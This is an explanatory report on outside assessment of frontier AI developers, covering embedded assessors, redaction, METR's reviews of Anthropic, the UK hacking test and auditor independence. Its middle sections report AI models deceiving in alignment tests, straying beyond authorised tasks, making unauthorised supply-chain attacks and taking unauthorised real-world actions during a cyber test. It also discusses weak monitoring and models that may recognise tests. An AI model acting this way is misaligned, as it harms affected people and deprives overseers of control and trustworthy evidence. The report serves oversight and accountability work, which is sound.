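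The other restriction prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Embedded access is most valuable for these models because outside researchers cannot test them. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also request more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse, and will publish a record of those decisions.

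Transluce describes its access to OpenAI as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes that OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible partners and valuable questions. Anthropic's terms are clearly broader, though six people from one organisation can examine only part of a large company. OpenAI could still keep its promise by widening access later, and it intends to host a more complete assessment by Transluce in early 2027.

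### Will embedded assessors grow too sympathetic?

Chiodo fears that assessors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will become part of the company and find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which overseers come to share the outlook of those they oversee.

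Some of METR's closeness to AI companies predates its access to them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

Chiodo is also right that assessors need to talk to staff, so keeping them apart would not solve the problem. The task is to get the benefit of those conversations while limiting their effect on the assessors' judgement.

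Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. Federal law bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work with a bank they supervised until a year has passed. Evidently, legislators saw a risk that examiners would grow too close to the banks, and regulators thought keeping them on site was worth that risk. But these rules do not show how often examiners are too lenient with a bank.

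Examiners already worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis, yet several of those banks needed government rescues. A permanent presence therefore does not ensure that examiners will give a timely warning or that anyone will act on it. The rescues do not show that friendship between examiners and bankers was to blame, since the examiners may have misjudged the risks or lacked support from their superiors.

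The comparison also makes the AI arrangement look better than it is. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. An embedded assessor therefore needs more protection against capture than a bank examiner does.

So far METR has been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. But sympathy may do most of its harm by keeping an assessor from asking certain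 questions, and readers of a report can't see which questions were never asked.

Rotation is one remedy, and nuclear regulators use it, but it loses knowledge each time an assessor leaves. If new assessors need two months to learn a company's systems, and a team of six is replaced all at once every six months, the team spends a third of its time learning. Replacing one person each month would keep four experienced assessors in place at any time, but it would still take twelve qualified people a year, and few people are qualified. A less demanding option, which Charnock et al. suggest, is for the assessors' colleagues who do not work at the developer to review the findings regularly. They would know less about the company, but they could ask why a criticism in an early draft had disappeared from a later one.

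Short assessments such as OpenAI's leave less time for friendships to form, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back next year for longer and on better terms still has a reason to be agreeable. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which can reduce the influence of a possible future job but don't reduce the wish to be invited back.

### Who decides what to redact?

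Chiodo thinks a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That claim goes too far, because some evidence would be unsafe to publish.

Edwards's objection that redaction will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one" is harder to answer. Amodei's proposal forbids Anthropic to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But a passage can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and the company could cite commercial sensitivity when it mainly wants to avoid embarrassment.

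In METR's November report on Anthropic's progress, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White refused on 4 December because the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

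Edwards was therefore right that commercial interests would influence what was redacted. The company also had a safety argument, since helping rivals move faster would undermine the slowdown Amodei wants. The ban on removing unfavourable findings seems to have worked in one respect, because METR's main conclusion, which White herself calls serious, reached the public.

Redaction removed the evidence behind METR's judgement, which makes the two objections worse in combination. Readers who suspect METR of sympathy for Anthropic would want to check its reasoning, but without that evidence they have to take its judgement on trust.

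Marking each redaction helps readers see where they are relying on that judgement. In March, METR (2026) marked all five redactions in its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and assessed the company's reasons for them. It found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though the passage was commercially sensitive. METR thought that disclosure in all five cases would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

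Other reports have been less open about what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues point out that it omitted some supporting context without marking every gap. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. If a report marks where evidence is missing and the assessor says whether the conclusion depends on it, readers can at least tell which claims to treat with care, even though they cannot check the evidence themselves.

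A trusted outsider could also read the full report in confidence. Byrne (2026) replied to White the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons for withholding information from the public do not justify withholding it from Parliament. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has duties to the organisation it oversees, whereas Byrne's committee answers to voters. Members of Byrne's committee may not be able to judge the technical evidence, but specialists at the UK AI Security Institute could read it for them under the same promise of confidentiality.

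## What have outside assessors found so far?

Most findings outsiders published in 2026 come from short projects with limited access. METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its current models was low, but criticised the company's evidence. The UK AI Security Institute supported OpenAI's view that its newest models have dangerous hacking abilities. No public evidence shows that any of this work stopped a release. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it acted on its own tests.

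### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on catastrophic risks from its models. One section covers misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low. Its previous report had rated the risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

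Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm in secret. Others concern the models' aims, and Anthropic considered it "very unlikely" that a model had a severe, general misalignment that nobody had found. Further claims concern controls, such as monitoring of the models' work inside the company, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. Anthropic thought these controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it already knew about, but considered them only "somewhat likely" to work against a general misalignment it had missed.

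Anthropic had four kinds of evidence that its models had no such hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training that researchers had designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. It judged that two of these made hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify "very unlikely" only if they would fail for different reasons. If Anthropic's tests cannot detect some kind of misalignment, they may have missed it in the earlier models too, in which case the good record of those models adds little evidence.

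Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had much less access than METR's staff at Anthropic have now. They relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR had also received other non-public evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

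METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. A model with bad aims is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if it can't carry out a long, complicated operation without people noticing, even when the company has misjudged the model's aims and its monitoring is poor.

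Relying on a model's limited abilities is a problem because each new model has fewer limits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that the company's controls would fail to stop it. The overall risk is one in 2,000. If a more capable successor raises the 1% chance to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes one in 40. A "low" risk rating that depends on limited abilities therefore needs to be reassessed with each major release.

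Assessors also did not know exactly where those limits lay. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with remote access to the model and a little extra information from the company. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR wanted more time, tests and information to give a more confident answer. The tasks measured research skill, not secret sabotage, so the results bear only indirectly on the misalignment argument.

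Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Someone can hold this view and still guess that the risk is low. A clean result is weak evidence if the test often misses the problem. If there is the same 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and the company's tests catch half of all such models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 5%.

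Nobody knows how often the real tests miss problems. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledged some of these problems in its report, noting that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

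The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the company's main controls, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever Anthropic's reason for the redactions, they made the monitoring look better than it was. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because that conclusion did not depend much on the monitoring. The same examples could matter much more for a future model capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

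The review came too late to affect the release of Mythos 5, which had been on the market for more than four months. The review's most practical use is as a warning about later models. Once Anthropic could no longer argue that those models were incapable of causing a catastrophe, it would need better evidence about their aims, or better controls.

### Disagreements about automated research

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research and development. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

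Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the work alone.

If METR had seen only the report's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed in the review, so the review seems to have changed Anthropic's public account of the model but not its handling of it.

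By November, METR had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

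This disagreement matters more than the agreement about current risk, because an early warning threshold is useful only if the company notices a crossing while the danger is still low. The evidence did not settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. With more access, METR could challenge a specific judgement but could not reach a precise answer.

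### The UK test on a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether a model could break into a well-protected company network on its own. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network called Zero Energy. The network's builders planted no route in, though such tests often include a deliberate weakness for the model to find. They also reviewed the network's design for security, as a careful company would.

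The Institute tested three OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, included for comparison, failed every time.

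The attacks were cheap. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to the Institute's blog post about the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

Progress had also been quick. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's previous, more weakly defended network. The Institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

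GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 are strong evidence about this network, but its failure rate there could still be as high as about 22%, the 95% upper bound by the method that Rowan's auditor used. The larger uncertainty is about other networks and more realistic conditions. No security team was there to notice the intruder and shut it out. The Institute also made a setup error that gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. Without the error, the models might have needed longer or might have failed. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures show that the error alone did not make the network easy.

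The result is mainly evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra might do inside OpenAI if the company's controls failed. Because the safeguards were off, it does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a company.

OpenAI had already reached a similar view of the danger. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack against well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. By 1 September, Fortune (2026) reported, the company was describing Astra as the first model it planned to release that met the threshold.

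The Institute says its result supports the Critical rating for both Astra models. In the test, the models broke into a hardened network without help and did original security research to do it. This is good evidence that they meet the part of the Critical definition about carrying out attacks from a broad goal. Because the test used only one simulated network, it cannot establish that they could find unknown flaws in many real critical systems.

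Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each group. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite". Both did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels don't reliably indicate how difficult a challenge is for a model. The results show a large increase in ability, but it is less clear whether GPT-6 Astra can defeat many kinds of real system.

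A Critical rating is reasonable because only one part of the definition has to be true. But the Institute published its result after OpenAI had adopted the rating and released both models, so the test made the rating more credible to outsiders but was not the reason for it. Constantin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also used the occasion to tell organisations to reassess their defences.

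### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

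OpenAI had more to lose from this decision than from correcting a report, and its staff had the evidence while there was still time to act on it. The company had given some internal tests this kind of authority. According to OpenAI, employees may not use a model in the Astra line until it passes an alignment check.

OpenAI had already slowed down after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and delayed certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

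These decisions show that internal tests and incidents can change a developer's plans. But they aren't evidence that internal checks are more reliable than outside ones, since OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed staff warnings before the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders also can't tell from a single shelved model whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the models it released. An auditor could compare the results for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra to check whether OpenAI had moved the threshold.

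When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it presented the model as the best-aligned in the world (*GPT-6 Astra*). On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other systems depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI could still be right if it meant the model's average behaviour across many tests, but a customer who lets the model work on shared software would have good reason to care more about the Institute's finding.

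### What outside assessors did change

Outside assessors had a clearer effect on how Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins. In July the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

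Preparing evidence for METR led the company to find a gap in its own work before METR had assessed those transcripts. This benefit is easy to overlook when counting only the faults that assessors discover themselves.

The UK Institute uncovered another problem by accident during a test of Mythos 5's hacking abilities. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute published an account on 4 August. Anthropic then studied the transcripts and released its analysis on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

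Both organisations changed their practices. The Institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic announced changes to its security and alignment work in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in response to this case and its own incidents. It attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security, and also to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

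The documented effects of outside assessment are mostly corrections to reports, wider searches and safer testing. Assessors may have had more influence than the record shows, because a developer can fix a problem privately after an assessor points it out. Assessors have little chance to affect a release if they start work shortly before it or read a report months after it. METR published its tests of Mythos 5 on the day Anthropic released the model.

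### Audits or evaluations?

| Work | What the assessor examined | Type |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's argument that the risk was low | Limited audit, based on one document |
| METR's reviews of the automated research sections, May and November | Anthropic's claims and the evidence for them | Audits, with much more access in November |
| METR's tests of Mythos 5, June | The model's skill at software and research tasks | Evaluation |
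| The UK Institute's network test, December | Whether three models could break into a simulated company | Evaluation |
| Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra | The model's hacking abilities | Evaluation |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Whether the model met the company's alignment standards | Internal evaluation |

METR's reviews count as audits in the broad sense because they test a developer's claims. The October review is borderline even at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, because Jurkovic and colleagues did not query any models or inspect the monitoring system whose weakness they suspected. The criteria were also loose. Cotra warns that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" while developers seldom make structured claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute.

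The network test had clearer criteria for success, but it examined no claim about how OpenAI runs its business.

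## What makes an auditor independent?

An auditor is independent if it can reach a conclusion the client dislikes, and publish it, without losing money, work or access. By that measure, none of the assessors now working inside frontier developers is fully independent, because the developers chose them and can decline to invite them back. A randomised trial in India found that pollution auditors reported far more honestly after changes to who appointed, paid and checked them. But the trial involved dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while frontier AI has few auditors and few clients.

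### The parts of independence

Outsiders can check independence more easily if they take it in parts.

| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Appointment, payment and dismissal | Who chose the auditor, who pays, and who can end the work |
| Financial interests | Shares or options in the client or its rivals, including those of close relatives |
| Other services | What else the auditor sells to the client, and whether it helped design what it now checks |
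| Job moves | Recent employers, job offers and talks about jobs |
| Funders and shared beliefs | Who finances the auditor, what else they invest in, and which risks the auditor and client might both overlook |
| Freedom to report | Who can edit, delay or block the report |

An auditor can be independent in some ways but not in others. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its work inside Anthropic depends operationally on the company's laptops, internal tools and continued permission.

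METR is also only partly free to report what it finds. Anthropic could redact the November assessment of its progress, but METR could say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a useful overall test, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff should imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then "have materially less trust in the assessment". This test covers apparent bias as well as actual bias. An evaluator might judge a friend's company fairly, but readers cannot confirm that and must still decide whether to believe the report.

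### When the client chooses and pays

A company that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one or replace a strict one the next year. Auditors know this, and they can keep a client happy without lying. An audit involves many small judgements, such as whether a late review counts as a failure, and an auditor can settle each doubtful one in the client's favour.

The best-known example comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron, which hid large debts from investors and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put both sums at risk, so the firm had a strong reason to avoid a quarrel, though the fees do not prove that its staff gave in for money. Andersen collapsed in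 2002 after it was convicted over the shredding of Enron documents. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audit, but still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The economists knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

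An AI assessor who takes no fee can still face the same pressure. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that could make them lose access to future models.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure their pollution. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of any auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

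Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
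- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, but the engineers eventually rechecked some of them too, to see how honestly their auditors reported. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, such as dust and soot, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

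False reports of this kind were about 80% less common at the plants with the new arrangement, making up roughly 5% of readings. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they still found more honest reports under the new system, where firms had less to gain from a false report. Better auditors choosing to join the trial therefore cannot explain the result.

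The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, for instance, a plant could pay an assigned auditor on the side. Some false reporting continued even with all four changes. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

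### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's experience shows that a market of certified auditors can fail even when the regulator can punish bad ones. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the model behind the FRONTIER Act, praises the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers whose licences the government could revoke. Gujarat's auditors also competed for clients and could lose their certificates, and competition helped push the price of an audit below the cost of honest work. The American scheme could do better if officials inspected the verifiers' work, since Gujarat's regulator hardly examined the reports it received. But companies would still hire their own verifiers, who would therefore have a reason to please them.

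Rechecks could also work for factual claims about AI. In the imaginary audit of the developer Rowan, a second team could reopen a random 60 of the 300 files and check whether staff reviewed those cases on time. If the first auditor knew this might happen but not which files the team would open, skipping the work would be risky.

Rechecks are much harder for judgements about risk than for pollution readings. Pollution is a physical quantity with a legal limit, and two engineers can use the same instruments to measure it in the same way. Nobody has an instrument that shows whether a model has hidden aims, so two honest assessors may disagree. A fund that paid assessors according to how closely they agreed with a second opinion might reward them for repeating the conventional view instead of reporting an unusual danger.

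Random assignment is also less useful when there are few auditors to choose from. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms served the plants. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations, many of whom specialise in one kind of risk. If only two organisations can judge whether a model might help make a biological weapon, choosing between them at random does little to stop either from getting to know its clients well.

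Having few clients also makes it hard to limit an auditor's dependence on any one of them. Rules in other fields often set the limit for one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If one firm audited all six companies in the White House accord, charged each the same and did no other work, each client would supply about 17% of its fees, which is over both limits. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on other kinds of clients.

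Gujarat's regulator could also act on an honest report. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. A truthful audit of an AI developer may change less if it goes only to a board that can ignore it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

### Shares, side work and job moves

AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and other assessors founded in December 2025. The standard bars developers from controlling the evaluator or making payment depend on the result, and it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman's post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) describes several gaps in the standard.

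Evaluators must state on the checklist whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer "No". Citing METR's own published disclosures, Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A reader who saw only the checklist answer would not have learned of those talks. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

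Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works as an embedded assessor at OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but still allows Goodfire to do the work. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but cannot vote on the relevant recommendations.

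A rival's influence could make a report too harsh, which would also mislead readers. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Elon Musk had suggested American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rivals have the skills to do these reviews, but their reports could be too harsh because they could profit from a bad result.

Providing other services to a lab creates a different conflict, because an auditor may later have to review its own work, and few people judge their own work harshly. Goodfire's research at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers. If OpenAI used that research to build a safety control, Goodfire would be a poor choice to audit it later, however honest its staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

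Very strict independence rules would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Many experts hold shares in AI companies, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. An engineer who left a developer's monitoring team last year may know which logs to ask for, but may also want to protect former colleagues or settle a dispute. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the client, while other team members disclose theirs. Recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This seems a sensible compromise as long as the lead auditor understands the technical work well enough to challenge the former employee.

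### The dispute over effective altruism

In 2026 critics also attacked the assessors' beliefs and funding. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its supporters see advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and charities linked to the movement paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Some supporters have also worked for AI companies or invested in them.

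Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Another METR employee had recently left Anthropic.

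Bak-Coleman objects to the whole network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move between all of them. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity funded by oil investors paid for their environmental inspectors. Few people would call those inspectors independent just because the money had passed through a charity. He exempts a few members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including the Center for Democracy & Technology.

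Gyges traces funding and personal ties that link Anthropic to METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported the research organisation that METR split off from. METR later received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected this money to reach METR but concedes that this is unproven. Gyges also argues that free use of AI models that other customers pay for is a form of payment worth millions of dollars.

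METR replies that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. It acknowledges that it uses models for free and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

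METR also never asked for all the authority that critics say it lacks. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not intended to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Amodei, not METR, made the comparison with bank supervisors that Gyges finds so misleading. The statement is a good defence of METR's honesty, but it weakens the case for treating METR's presence as sufficient oversight of Anthropic.

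The critics have shown that the ties exist, but not that they changed any finding. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence, monitoring and redactions in its reviews. It is also unclear which way the ties would bias an assessor. One who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe might judge a developer more harshly, while one who shares friends and funders with its staff might be more lenient.

A subtler risk is that people with the same beliefs overlook the same things. METR's main purpose is to find out whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, and Anthropic worries about this too. An assessor and a client who both focus on catastrophe may pay too little attention to a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers, and banning assessors from owning shares in their clients wouldn't change that. A developer could reduce this risk by letting a second assessor from a different background,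 such as consumer protection or medicine, help decide what the audit covers.

These ties are common because the field is small, but they can still do harm. METR's own test depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, and many outsiders would trust a report less if they knew that an evaluator was discussing a job with the client. METR can address this concern by both disclosing the talks and keeping that evaluator from working on the report's conclusions.

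### What the remedies would cost

| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | Cost in expertise or speed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial ties | Auditors who profit when the client does | Loses experts who hold shares they cannot sell | Friendships and the need for access |
| Central fund | Fear of losing a fee | Companies or governments need time to set it up | The client's choice of auditor, unless someone else assigns one |
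| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The regulator may choose badly, and new auditors need time to learn the systems | Beliefs that most of the field shares |
| Mandatory rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | Knowledge leaves with each auditor | Future clients who also prefer leniency |
| Disclosure | Hidden ties | A few days of paperwork, and some loss of privacy | The ties themselves |
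| Public auditors | Dependence on the company's money | Governments must compete with AI companies for scarce staff | Political pressure |

Rotation alone may not make auditors independent. In Gujarat, auditors already had to leave a plant after three years, yet they filed false reports on a large scale. An auditor known for leniency could find another plant that wanted a lenient report. Rotation might do more good if someone other than the client chose the next auditor.

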